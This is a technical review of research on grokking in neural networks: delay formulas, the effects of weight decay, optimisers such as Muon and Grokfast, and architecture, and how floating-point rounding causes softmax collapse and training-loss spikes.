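The simulations used 100 examples, 1,000 features, a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. For random features of this kind, a sharper version of the second bound gives a t₂ of at least about 12,000 steps. The measured times followed the predicted trends. The time to generalise rose in inverse proportion to the weight decay, fewer examples made the model fit sooner, and both times grew logarithmically with the size of the initial weights. Adding features had little effect.

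These simulations test the timing formula better than they test learning. The correct weights had a norm of 1 and each feature had a variance of 1/1,000, so a model that always output 0 would have a squared test error of 0.001, well below the 0.01 threshold for generalising. A model could therefore pass the threshold once its random starting weights had decayed, without learning anything about the correct ones.

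The same caveat applies to the main test on a nonlinear network. Xu and colleagues trained both layers of a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units on 50 examples whose correct output was always 0. Weight decay, sample size, width and initial weight size affected the two times in broadly the same way as in regression. In another experiment, only the network's output layer was trained, to match a single artificial neuron. Weaker decay again lengthened the delay, but larger initial weights mostly widened the gap between training and test loss without making it last much longer.

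### When the features can change

Lyu and colleagues derived a similar formula for homogeneous networks, a broader class in which the features can change. The initial weights are α times a fixed list of values, with α very large and the weight decay very small. They set the initial outputs to zero because such large weights would otherwise produce huge random outputs and make training unstable.

Early in training, the weights shrink but keep almost the same direction, so their size is about αe^(−λt). Time here is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, since the proof treats training as a continuous process. While the weights are large, a tiny change of direction has a large effect on the outputs. The network can therefore fit the training set while behaving like a linear model with fixed features, the lazy regime. This stops working when αe^(−λt) is no longer large, which happens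 at about

t = ln(α)/λ

or ln(α)/(ηλ) steps. The proof also explains why the change can be abrupt. For any small fraction c, the network is still lazy at (1 − c) times this value, and by (1 + c) times this value it has reached a candidate for the solution with the smallest weights. The window between them becomes narrow relative to the total delay as α grows.

A two-layer network was trained on addition modulo 97, using 40% of the table, a learning rate (η) of 0.002 and a weight decay (λ) of 0.0001. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, while test accuracy was still close to chance. Test accuracy jumped to 100% after about ten times as many steps. The formula's basic unit, 1/(ηλ), is 5 million steps here, so the formula gives roughly the right timescale. Raising the initialisation multiplier from 1 to 100 delayed the jump, as did reducing the weight decay. With no weight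 decay, the network still generalised eventually, but gradually.

Another of their tasks was to fill in a 97-by-97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. The model fitted the known entries in about 10 steps, but its test loss fell only after about a million steps. During the early phase, it gave 0 for every missing entry. With α = 10, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, the formula gives 230,000 steps. At an α this modest, the formula indicates only the order of magnitude.

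The theorem has a gap that Xu and colleagues point out. The late solution satisfies the conditions that a smallest-weight solution must satisfy, but other solutions can satisfy them too. Even if the network does find the smallest weights, they need not generalise. Lyu and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple classifier in which decay favours rules that use few inputs:

- **The correct rule uses few inputs.** The label depended on 3 of 100,000 inputs, and there were 256 training examples. The network fitted them, failed on the test set, and later reached 100% test accuracy.
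- **The correct rule uses many inputs.** With 32 training examples, the network reached 100% test accuracy early. Much later its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which is chance for two classes.

They call the second pattern "misgrokking". It differs from anti-grokking in that the network generalised promptly and weight decay caused the later drop in generalisation, whereas Prakash and Martin saw their larger collapse without any weight decay. Weight decay makes the network reach a solution with small weights sooner, which helps only on tasks where that solution generalises.

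### The norm-separation delay law

The formulas so far start from the initial weights, but a network's norm can grow a great deal while it memorises. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, start the clock at memorisation instead. They propose that the delay is proportional to

ln(V_mem/V_post) / γ

where V_mem is the squared weight norm when the network has fitted its training set, V_post is the squared norm after it has grokked, and γ is the rate at which the squared norm shrinks.

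| Source | Delay in steps | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Michaud and Tegmark | About ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηλ) | Informal argument, tested on several kinds of network |
| Xu and colleagues | Generalisation no sooner than a logarithm divided by 4ηλ | Proof for linear regression |
| Lyu and colleagues | About ln(α)/(ηλ) | Proof for very large initial weights and continuous training |
| Truong and colleagues | Proportional to ln(V_mem/V_post)/γ | Derivation that treats the network as nearly linear after memorisation, tested in 293 runs |

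Most of the 293 runs trained a one-layer transformer on half of an addition table. In ten runs with modulus 97 and a weight decay of 1, the delay averaged 1,000 steps, while the formula predicted 1,251. Across seven moduli from 53 to 127, the predicted and measured delays correlated at 0.91. Larger moduli had shorter delays because the norm was lower at memorisation and higher at the end. On a different task, working out whether three particular bits in a string contain an odd number of ones, the norm was higher at the end than at memorisation, and none of the 15 runs showed a delay.

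Other results fit the law less well. It implies that reducing the learning rate by a factor of 20 should lengthen the delay by roughly the same factor. When Truong and colleagues made that reduction, from 0.002 to 0.0001, the time to generalise rose from 840 steps to about 100,000, a factor of 119. They also found a longer delay for multiplication modulo 97 than for addition, which they attribute to the larger norm at memorisation. But the ratio of squared norms was about 24 for multiplication and 14 for addition, so its logarithm was only a fifth larger for multiplication, while the delay was 3.5 times as long.

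With ηλ at 0.1%, weight decay alone would have shrunk the squared norm by 0.2% per step, because shrinking every weight by 0.1% shrinks the squared norm by twice that. The squared norm actually shrank by 0.14% per step, which Truong and colleagues mistakenly describe as faster than decay alone. The contraction was slower, presumably because the training gradient opposed the decay. This weakens the derivation's assumption that the training gradient is negligible after memorisation. The derivation's own condition for treating the network as linear also calls for a width far above 2,000. The transformer's width was 128, although Truong and colleagues argue that the close exponential fits make up for this.

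The law can still roughly predict the delay. Truong and colleagues estimated the final norm and the contraction rate from a short stretch of training after memorisation, and used them to predict the delay in 60 runs. The average error was 35%, and 57 of the predictions were too long. They calibrated the method on a single modulus, learning rate and weight decay, so its accuracy for other settings is unknown.

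### Too little decay and too much

Truong and colleagues also varied weight decay by a factor of more than 1,000, with ten seeds at each setting. They used a learning rate of 0.001 and a modulus of 97.

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average step at which they generalised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0/10 | – |
| 0.01 | 0/10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10/10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10/10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10/10 | 3,150 |
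| 1 | 10/10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3/10 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0/10 | – |

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1 cut the time to generalise by a factor of six. That time includes fitting the training set, which stronger decay does not speed up, so the delay itself should shrink by more than a factor of six.

Truong and colleagues say that grokking failed at weight decays of 0.01 and below because the weight norm barely fell, leaving no gap between the memorised and general solutions. A simpler explanation is that the runs, at 15,000 steps, were too short. Extrapolating from the result at 0.1 suggests that grokking at 0.01 would take over 100,000 steps.

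The failure at strong decay is different, because more time does not reliably fix it. In the two-weight example, suppose that the correct answer to the training example is 10 instead of 0, so that w₁ should be 1. The training loss pulls w₁ towards 1 and decay pulls it towards 0, and it settles where they balance:

w₁ = 100/(100 + λ)

The model predicts 9.9 with a decay of 1, but with a decay of 100 it predicts 5, however long it trains. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar failure in their addition network, where training accuracy eventually collapsed when the decay was above a fairly small threshold.

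At a weight decay of 2, the squared weight norm in Truong and colleagues' transformer was about 600 both at memorisation and at the end. Their formula gives no delay when the two norms are equal, but the three runs that generalised at this decay took longer than any others in the table. As weight decay increases, the formula therefore fails before the network loses the ability to learn.

Ootani found the same rise and fall in the 11,856-weight transformer, trained on 80% of the table for (a + b) mod 10. The threshold for grokking was again 70% test accuracy.

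| Weight decay | Grok rate | Average best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 1 | 0% | 2% |

At a decay of 1, the networks scored below the roughly 10% expected from guessing digits at random. The same decay was among the best settings for Truong and colleagues' transformer, so a value that works well for one network can fail badly for another. Part of the difference is due to the learning rate, which was three times as high in Ootani's experiments, making each step of decay three times as strong.

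One of Ootani's grok rates, 27%, cannot come from the ten seeds reported for every setting, because ten runs can only produce multiples of 10%. It matches another experiment in the same paper, on the effect of the number of processor threads, in which 81 of 300 runs grokked on the same task at a decay of 0.01. With a stricter threshold of 80% test accuracy, the rate at this setting is 17%, which is also impossible with ten runs.

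The mislabelled figure does not undermine the main pattern, and 300 runs give a more precise rate than ten. In another experiment with 100 seeds, the rate was 86% at a decay of 0.1, close to the 90% in the table. The difference between 20% with no decay and 27% at 0.01 is too small to interpret, because the 20% comes from only two successes in ten runs.

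## How do the optimiser and the architecture change the delay?

The choice of optimiser or architecture can change the grokking delay several-fold, but many comparisons also differ in learning rate or weight decay. When weight decay is tuned separately for each architecture, the delays of transformers and simpler networks on modular addition differ by less than a factor of two. Muon's advantage over AdamW depends heavily on the settings used for each. Some choices also prevent a network from generalising at all, often because they stop it from fitting its training set.

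### Depth and activation functions

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* measured the delay from 99% training accuracy to 99% test accuracy in networks trained on 20% of the addition table modulo 97. Most of these networks were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist of fully connected layers without attention. To stabilise training, the 8-layer MLP used residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output; layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network to a standard spread; and gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update.

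| Layers | Width | Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 0.002 | 4/5 | 72,000 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.002 | 0/5 | – |
| 8, stabilised | 512 | 0.002 | 3/5 | 33,000 |
| 4 | 512 | 0.0005 | 5/5 | 45,600 |

The researchers conclude that deeper networks need stabilisation to grok. The last row weakens this conclusion, because a 4-layer network without stabilisation grokked every time with more width, less weight decay and a higher learning rate. The average for two layers is also misleading, because one run took 210,000 steps and the other three took 20,000 to 32,000. The 8-layer networks were therefore not clearly faster.

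The paper gives two incompatible explanations for the 4-layer failure. The first is that the networks could not escape the memorised solution, but they never reached 99% training accuracy. The second is that weight decay was too strong for them to memorise the training set, which fits the data better. Even at width 512, a weight decay of 0.002 prevented the 4-layer network from fitting its training set, while 0.001 gave the shortest delay, about 25,000 steps.

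The same change of settings reversed the ranking of activation functions, which determine how each hidden unit responds to its input. ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, GELU is a smooth version of ReLU, and tanh maps every input to a value between −1 and 1. The table gives the number of 4-layer MLPs that grokked and their average delay.

| Activation | Addition, width 256, decay 0.002 | Addition, width 512, decay 0.0005 | Multiplication, width 512, decay 0.001 |
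|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0/5 | 5/5, 45,600 | 5/5, 24,400 |
| ReLU | 2/5, 266,000 | 5/5, 196,800 | 5/5, 93,200 |
| Tanh | 3/5, 243,000 | 2/5, 188,000 | 3/5, 103,000 |

GELU was about four times faster than ReLU, but only when the network could memorise the training data. The researchers suggest that the activation function changes how quickly the weights shrink to the size at which the network generalises. In single runs, that size was almost the same for both functions. But their reported 6.9-fold difference in speed compares runs with different weight decay. At the same decay, GELU took 54,000 steps and ReLU 180,000, a factor of 3.3.

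### Transformers and MLPs

The study first compared a one-layer transformer with a 4-layer GELU MLP and found average delays of 50,800 and 45,600 steps, a ratio of 1.11. When the researchers tuned weight decay separately for each architecture, the transformer's delay stayed at 50,800 steps but the MLP's fell to 26,800, which raised the ratio to 1.90. On multiplication, the ratio was 1.42.

They attribute the small first ratio to a poor choice of weight decay for the transformer, but poor tuning of the transformer would have made the ratio larger. The transformer's five-seed average did not change when its weight decay went from 1 to 5, so the whole increase came from better settings for the MLP. The transformer's results were also much more variable, with a standard deviation of 38,700 steps in the final comparison.

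The MLPs were trained using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which moves the weights along a running sum of recent gradients, while the transformers were trained using AdamW, which also adjusts the step for each weight according to the typical size of its gradients. The study acknowledges that it could not fully separate the effects of architecture and optimiser. It included no MLP trained with AdamW or transformer trained with SGD, so the factor of 1.90 could come from either the architecture or the optimiser.

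The best weight decay was 5,000 times larger for the transformer than for the MLP, but the two values aren't directly comparable because the optimisers apply decay differently. The MLP's learning rate was 30 times higher, and SGD's momentum of 0.9 multiplies the effect of decay by about ten in the usual implementation. Per step, decay therefore shrank the transformer's weights only about 17 times as fast as the MLP's. The finding that grokking needs a narrow range of decay applies mainly to the MLP, which grokked reliably from 0.0001 to 0.001. The transformer grokked in every run from 0.1 to 5, the highest value tested.

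The inputs also differ. The MLP adds the embeddings of a and b before its first layer, so it must give (a, b) and (b, a) the same answer. For the MLP, a random 20% of ordered pairs therefore covers about 36% of unordered pairs. The transformer receives the position of each number and has to learn the symmetry. The MLP's built-in symmetry probably explains why the test accuracy of a 2-layer MLP stayed at about 20% during pre-grokking. The study describes this as near chance, but chance is 1%, and 20% fits the symmetric memorisation that Varma and colleagues mention.

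In *Exploring Grokking*, an earlier comparison, Hu, Zhou and Yu (2024) saw grokking in a transformer but not in an MLP or an LSTM, an older type of network for sequences. However, they trained the transformer with a weight decay of 1 and the other two with plain Adam, and they acknowledge that the missing decay may explain the result.

### Layer normalisation

*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) reports that moving layer normalisation within a one-layer transformer greatly changes how quickly it groks. The networks still converge on periodic solutions like the one that Nanda and colleagues found.

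Normalisation can also stop the weight norm from controlling the delay. If a network normalises its last hidden layer, scaling that layer's values up or down does not change the output. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) finds that the norm controls the timing again when the normalisation is removed. Delay formulas based on the total norm may therefore fail in normalised transformers.

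*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) found that adding layer normalisation prevented generalisation in a setup that otherwise produced grokking. The experiment held the weight norm fixed and used a high effective learning rate, meaning large updates relative to the size of the weights. The paper attributes the failure to normalisation making the inputs to the attention layer much larger, which made attention harder to train. Applying weight decay to the normalisation layers' scale parameters solved the problem.

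The effects of other architectural changes can also depend on what accompanies them. Yıldırım accelerated grokking with a transformer that keeps its internal vectors on a sphere, which alters several properties at once. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) tested combinations of these properties in 960 runs and found that projecting onto the sphere helped in some combinations but not in others.

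### Muon against AdamW

Muon works on whole weight matrices. It keeps a running average B of recent gradients for each matrix and decomposes it as

B = UΣVᵀ

where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of the gradient along each. Muon then updates the weights with UVᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength, so weak but persistent directions are not drowned out by strong ones. In practice it approximates UVᵀ with five rounds of a matrix formula, the Newton–Schulz iteration. Muon trains only the inner matrices, and AdamW still trains the embeddings and the output layer.

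*Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold, 2025) reported that Muon reduced the average time to 95% test accuracy from 153 epochs to 103. The average covers several tasks with training fractions of 50–80%, at which the grokking delay is often short.

Janati and colleagues compared AdamW and Muon on addition modulo 113, training networks without layer normalisation on 30% of the addition table. They counted a network as generalising from the first of five consecutive checks with at least 95% test accuracy. They tried eleven settings for AdamW and nine for Muon, with one seed per setting, then ran one selected setting per optimiser with five seeds.

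| Settings compared | AdamW steps | Muon steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected settings, median of five seeds | 8,300 | 5,400 | 1.54 |
| Fastest setting of each, one seed | 6,300 | 5,400 | 1.17 |
| Average of all settings that grokked, one seed each | 30,486 | 13,011 | 2.34 |

For AdamW, Janati and colleagues chose the fastest setting whose test accuracy never fell back below 95% in the first sweep. All nine Muon settings fell back below 95% after grokking, so for Muon they chose the fastest overall. The ratio of 1.54 therefore compares an AdamW setting chosen for speed and stability with a Muon setting chosen for speed alone.

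Comparing Muon and AdamW at their fastest settings is not fair either. AdamW's fastest setting, with a learning rate of 0.01, was unusable. On five seeds, three runs never held 95% accuracy and all five ended near chance. The average over all settings depends on which settings the researchers included, and it leaves out four AdamW settings that never grokked. In the sweep, AdamW took 52,500 steps at the common learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1, and using that setting for the comparison would have made Muon look almost ten times faster.

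Muon's timing was more consistent. Across the five seeds, it grokked after 5,300 to 5,400 steps, while AdamW took 4,000 to 11,700. Muon's lead was larger in harder conditions, though these comparisons used single runs. Halving the network's width raised the ratio to 4.8. When training used 20% of the table, Muon grokked after 15,100 steps. AdamW had not grokked by 100,000 steps, and it might have done so later or never.

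Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, tested which part of Muon makes it faster than AdamW, training on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97. Muon first reached 95% test accuracy after 1,856 steps on average, and AdamW after 2,372. Muon took 1,744 steps with its equalisation of directions but without an extra scaling factor, and 3,088 with only the scaling factor. Equalising the directions therefore accounts for the speed-up.

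Equalising less exactly, with one Newton–Schulz round instead of five, reduced the time to first success to 1,544 steps, but accuracy often fell again, and the network did not stay above 95% until step 3,136. Which optimiser is faster therefore depends on whether the delay is measured to the first success or to lasting success.

The advantage also depends on the task. On subtraction, Muon took 8,925 steps and AdamW took 5,850. Wang attributes Muon's slower result to the scaling factor and says that both versions without it beat AdamW. However, the five-round version took 6,230 steps, so only the one-round version was faster than AdamW.

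### Grokfast

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, treat the gradients of each weight over time as a signal. They assume that its fast fluctuations drive memorisation and its slow trend drives generalisation, and they amplify the trend. At each training step, the method does the following for every weight:

1. Compute the current gradient g as usual.
2. Average the gradients from the last 100 steps.
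3. Multiply this average by a gain of 5 and add it to g.
4. Give the result to the ordinary optimiser.

A gradient that stays at 1 becomes 6, while one that alternates between 1 and −1 has an average of zero and stays the same. Because Adam largely cancels out any overall rescaling of the gradients, the benefit must come from changing the balance between slow and fast components. A second version saves memory by replacing the stored gradients with a running average m, updated as

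m ← 0.98m + 0.02g

and then adding 2m to g.

The main test used a two-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 97. Each row gives the number of steps to 95% test accuracy.

| Method | Steps | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39,890 | – |
| Grokfast | 2,940 | 13.6 |
| Grokfast, switched on after the network has fitted its training set | 1,920 | 20.8 |
| Grokfast with weight decay of 0.01 | 790 | 50.5 |
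| Running-average version with weight decay of 0.005 | 910 | 43.8 |

The headline 50-fold reduction in training steps came from using Grokfast with weight decay, compared with training that used neither. The filter alone reduced the steps by a factor of 13.6. It also made each step 2.4 times slower, so the combined method was 20 times faster in real time. The running-average version barely slowed each step. Training on only the slow component of the gradient did not converge.

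Lee and colleagues tuned the settings for each task. On 1,000 MNIST digits with oversized initial weights, they report a 22-fold speed-up with a gain of 0.1 and a weight decay of 2. A gain of 0.1 strengthens a constant gradient by only 10%, so the weight decay may account for much of the speed-up.

Later tests found much smaller effects. *NeuralGrok* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used the original Grokfast settings and gave every method a weight decay of 0.001. On multiplication modulo 97, ordinary training needed 1,280 steps and Grokfast needed 1,150. Grokfast was slightly slower on addition. On subtraction, it cut the number of steps from 4,330 to 2,990, and the running-average version needed 1,340 but was unstable. Ordinary training was about 30 times faster than Lee and colleagues' baseline on the same multiplication task, so there was far less delay to remove.

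Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, tested Grokfast on five tasks with ten seeds each and found no significant speed-up, the largest being a factor of 1.23. On MNIST with squared error, all ten runs without Grokfast grokked, but only one with it did. Both research groups were promoting rival methods and had little reason to tune Grokfast, so their results show that its benefit is not guaranteed, but do not rule one out.

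Two methods that each speed up grokking can prevent it when combined. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) added Grokfast to a training objective that already sped up grokking by shaping the network's internal representations. At a gain of 2, none of ten runs grokked. Some runs grokked at weaker gains, but adding Grokfast never sped up grokking further.

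### Learning rate, batch size and outright failure

A higher learning rate generally makes a network generalise sooner. In Wang's experiments with AdamW, raising the rate from 0.0003 to 0.003 cut the average time to first reach 95% test accuracy from 6,750 steps to 838. But accuracy did not stay above 95% until about step 7,600 at the lower rate and step 7,800 at the higher one, so the increase did not bring lasting generalisation any sooner.

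*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates that networks also memorise faster at higher learning rates, with the time to fit the training set proportional to the learning rate to the power −0.85. There is less evidence on batch size. In the same paper's model of learning times, a fitted parameter fell from 17.6 to 7.2 when full-batch updates replaced smaller batches, but this drop does not measure a speed-up in steps.

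A run with a low learning rate can look like a failure if training stops too early. In *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (2026), none of five networks generalised within 600 epochs at a rate of 0.00001, while all did at rates of 0.00005 and above. One of the slow runs reached 99% test accuracy at epoch 1,527 when training continued. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) varied the rate from 0.00003 to 0.01 in 108 runs on several operations. The rate changed how quickly the networks grokked, but they grokked the same operations at every rate and never grokked the others.

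In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026), all five runs with weight decay grokked on addition modulo 113, after about 5,500 epochs on average, and none of the five without it did. Replacing weight decay with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, also gave no grokking at any of the five strengths tested. Power and colleagues' main run grokked without weight decay, so the runs that failed to grok here may have needed more training.

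Changing the optimiser can also let a network learn a task it otherwise cannot even memorise. On the five-number task (ac + bd − e) mod 7, Zhou and colleagues found that standard training fitted neither the training set nor the test set in a million steps. Rescaling every gradient to the same length was enough for the network to learn it. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) obtained grokking without weight decay by changing the softmax function, which suggests that some failures come from the computer's arithmetic.

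## How does rounding error block or disturb grokking?

In a network that has memorised its training set, rounding error can reduce the gradient of the correct answer's logit to zero. Without weight decay, this can stop the network from learning before it generalises. Rounding error can also cause sudden spikes in the training loss, which coincide with gains in test accuracy in some experiments and with large drops in others. Computing the loss accurately removes the spikes.

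### Softmax collapse

A computer stores each value with a limited number of significant binary digits. The usual 32-bit format has 24, so the smallest number above 1 it can represent is 1 + 2⁻²³, or about 1.00000012. The computer rounds any result between 1 and that number to the nearer of the two.

Standard software subtracts the largest logit from all the logits before applying softmax, which stops the exponentials from overflowing. If the correct answer has the largest logit, its exponential becomes exp(0) = 1, and the softmax denominator is 1 + e^(−m). Here m is the margin by which the correct logit beats all the wrong ones together:

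m = z(correct) − log [sum of exp z(j) over the wrong answers j]

The correct answer's probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to its logit is p − 1. With m = 16, e^(−m) is about 0.00000011, adding it to 1 rounds to 1.00000012, and the gradient is nonzero. With m = 17, e^(−m) is about 0.00000004, and the sum rounds to exactly 1, so the computed loss and gradient are both zero. Prieto and colleagues call this failure softmax collapse. Other rounding differences can change which random seeds grok, but softmax collapse is systematic and affects every example with a large enough margin.

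Papers disagree slightly about the margin at which softmax collapses. Prieto and colleagues assume that any number below 2⁻²³ disappears when added to 1, which corresponds to a margin of 23 ln 2, or 15.9. That would be true if the computer cut off the extra digits. With rounding to the nearest number, an addition disappears only if it is smaller than half the gap between 1 and the next larger number, or 2⁻²⁴. Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, derives that softmax collapses in a format with b significant binary digits when the margin m exceeds b ln 2. For 32-bit numbers this gives 16.6, which is why a margin of 16 still registers.

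| Format | Significant binary digits | Gap above 1 | Margin at which softmax collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16-bit) | 8 | 0.008 | 5.5 |
| float16 (16-bit) | 11 | 0.001 | 7.6 |
| float32 | 24 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 16.6 |
| float64 | 53 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.7 |

In bfloat16, the correct answer loses its gradient once the network gives it a probability of about 99.6%. In the modulo-113 task, if all 112 wrong logits are equal, a margin of 16.6 means that the correct logit exceeds each of them by about 21.4, because the wrong logits' exponentials add up.

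The wrong answers keep their gradients because floating-point numbers are spaced much more finely near zero than near 1. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the example of a correct answer with logit 9 and two wrong answers with logits of −9. The true gradients are about −3.0 × 10⁻⁸ for the correct answer and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for each wrong one. Standard software returns a gradient of zero for the correct answer, so training still pushes the wrong logits down but no longer pushes the correct one up.

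Prieto and colleagues tested whether this loss is enough to stop learning. They took a network that was generalising and, from epoch 6,000, multiplied the correct answer's logit by zero at every step, and the network stopped improving. Unlike the rounding error, this intervention also changes the gradients of the wrong answers.

### Why the margins grow

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its logits by the same factor above 1 lowers the loss without changing any answer. Prieto and colleagues call lowering the loss this way naïve loss minimisation. In a homogeneous network with three layers of weights, increasing every weight by 10% multiplies every logit by 1.1³, or 1.33. If the correct logit is 10 above each of 112 equal incorrect logits, this scaling widens the gap to 13.3 and lowers the loss from 0.005 to 0.0002.

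The measured updates largely followed the scaling direction. After the networks had fitted their training sets, the cosine similarity between the two reached 0.9 (1 means identical directions) in the output layers. Networks with bias terms, which are not exactly homogeneous, behaved similarly.

Weight decay opposes this growth by shrinking the weights along the same direction. With squared error, the growth does not lower the loss. With cross-entropy and no weight decay, nothing stops the margins from growing until softmax collapses.

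Networks reach this state easily on modular arithmetic because they receive each number as a separate symbol, which makes the training pairs easy to memorise. When Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random 14-digit binary code instead, memorising became harder, and training and test accuracy rose together without weight decay.

### Preventing collapse

The main experiments of Prieto and colleagues trained an MLP with two hidden layers of 200 units on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. When the training set was large enough, test accuracy started to rise but stopped rising when softmax collapse began. This happened earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic, and 16-bit arithmetic gave the lowest test accuracy. When the network was trained on only 40% of the addition table, test accuracy stayed at chance even with 64-bit softmax.

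More digits only postpone collapse, so Prieto and colleagues also replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly. Their version, StableMax, uses

s(x) = x + 1 for x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) for x < 0

and divides each s(x) by the sum over all answers. Suppose the correct logit is 10 and the 112 others are −10. Softmax gives the correct answer a probability that differs from 1 by only 0.0000002, but StableMax gives it 0.52. For StableMax to collapse in 32-bit arithmetic, the logits would have to reach about 43,000 and −43,000.

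With StableMax, the same MLP grokked on 40% of the table without weight decay. Its weight norm increased substantially as it grokked, which is strong evidence that grokking does not require a falling norm. The result is weaker evidence about rounding, because StableMax also changes the loss. Softmax gradients shrink exponentially as the margin grows, and would be tiny at a margin of 16 even in exact arithmetic. StableMax gradients shrink far more slowly, so some of the benefit may come from larger gradients.

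StableMax is also a poor general replacement for softmax. It reduced a standard image classifier's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.3% to 65.9%. A small language model had the correct word among its top five predictions 51.9% of the time with StableMax, compared with 60.5% with softmax.

The other intervention, ⊥Grad, targets the growth of the logits. It removes the part of the gradient g that points along the weights θ:

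g⊥ = g − [(θ · g)/(θ · θ)] θ

For weights θ = (3, 4) and gradient g = (−1, −2), removing the part of g parallel to θ leaves (0.32, −0.24), which is perpendicular to θ. An update can then change the direction of the weight vector but barely increase its length. A transformer trained with this method on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no period of overfitting. On modular addition, the method was faster than the best weight decay that Prieto and colleagues found.

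They conclude that logit growth causes both the grokking delay and the eventual collapse. But projecting the gradient also keeps the weight norm almost constant when the steps are small. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had already removed most of the delay by holding the norm fixed, so their weight-norm explanation fits the result equally well.

Some simpler remedies failed. Dividing the logits by 100,000 only delayed the collapse. Label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct answer slightly below 1, prevented the collapse but also kept the network from generalising fully. Penalising large logits did produce grokking without weight decay.

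Softmax collapse may also explain the stall in Liu, Michaud and Tegmark's MNIST experiment with cross-entropy and oversized initial weights. When Prieto and colleagues repeated it, almost every training example was in collapse from early in training. With weight decay, the weights shrank, fewer examples were in collapse, and test accuracy rose. Without weight decay, every example was eventually in collapse and learning stopped.

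Plain gradient descent can fail because of a separate rounding error. If an update is very small compared with the weight, the computer rounds the new weight back to the old one. Prieto and colleagues found that a growing share of updates was lost this way when they trained on 30% of the addition table, and they could not show grokking with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. Adam mostly avoids this error because it enlarges small gradients, but enlarging them creates another problem.

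### Slingshots

Adam changes each weight by

η · a / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, a is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. If a gradient stays constant and is much larger than ε, its size cancels out and the step is about η. Even very small gradients can therefore produce full-sized steps.

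Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, found a repeating instability in networks trained this way. They used the set-up of Power and colleagues' main run, division modulo 97 without weight decay. The network fitted its training set by about step 300, after which training went through the following cycle:

1. The norm of the last layer's weights grew rapidly, while the network's internal features hardly changed.
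2. The training loss suddenly spiked, and the network misclassified some training examples.
3. The features changed rapidly and the norm levelled off, often as test accuracy jumped.

Thilak and colleagues call this cycle a slingshot. They report that, without explicit regularisation such as weight decay, grokking happens almost only when slingshots begin. This could explain how Power and colleagues' network grokked without weight decay.

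Part of their evidence came from changing ε. Larger values led to fewer slingshots and later grokking. With ε at 10⁻⁵, there were no slingshots and the network had not generalised after 500,000 steps. Stochastic gradient descent with momentum also produced neither slingshots nor generalisation in 1.5 million steps at any of three learning rates.

This evidence does not isolate the effect of the spikes, because a larger ε also shrinks every update late in training. For a steady gradient of 10⁻⁹, Adam's step is 9% of the learning rate when ε is 10⁻⁸ but 0.01% when ε is 10⁻⁵. The network may have failed to generalise because its weights had almost stopped changing. Prieto and colleagues also found that a large ε could stop learning before softmax collapse occurred.

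Slingshots are unnecessary for grokking when weight decay is present. In Thilak and colleagues' experiments, increasing weight decay made the slingshots disappear and led to high test accuracy much sooner, though training remained unstable in other ways. Many of the one-layer transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained also grokked without slingshots. Nanda and colleagues could produce slingshots by lowering the precision of the loss calculation, an early sign that rounding error was involved.

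### How rounding produces the spikes

*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces the spikes to a side effect of softmax collapse. In exact arithmetic, each example's gradient for the correct answer's logit cancels the gradients for the wrong answers' logits. The last layer has one list of weights per answer, and this cancellation keeps the average of those lists fixed under gradient descent. Softmax collapse sets the correct answer's gradient to zero, so the gradients no longer cancel and the average begins to drift.

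Let W be the average of the last layer's weights over the K answers, and let μ be the average feature vector that this layer receives. Let r be the total probability that the network still gives to wrong answers. Under simplifying assumptions about the geometry of the features, one step of gradient descent gives

- W → W − (ηr/K) μ
- μ → μ − ηr W

Each average pushes the other in the direction opposite to its own, so the two end up pointing in opposite directions, and both grow by a factor of 1 + ηr/√K per step. Liu, Cao and colleagues call this numerical feature inflation.

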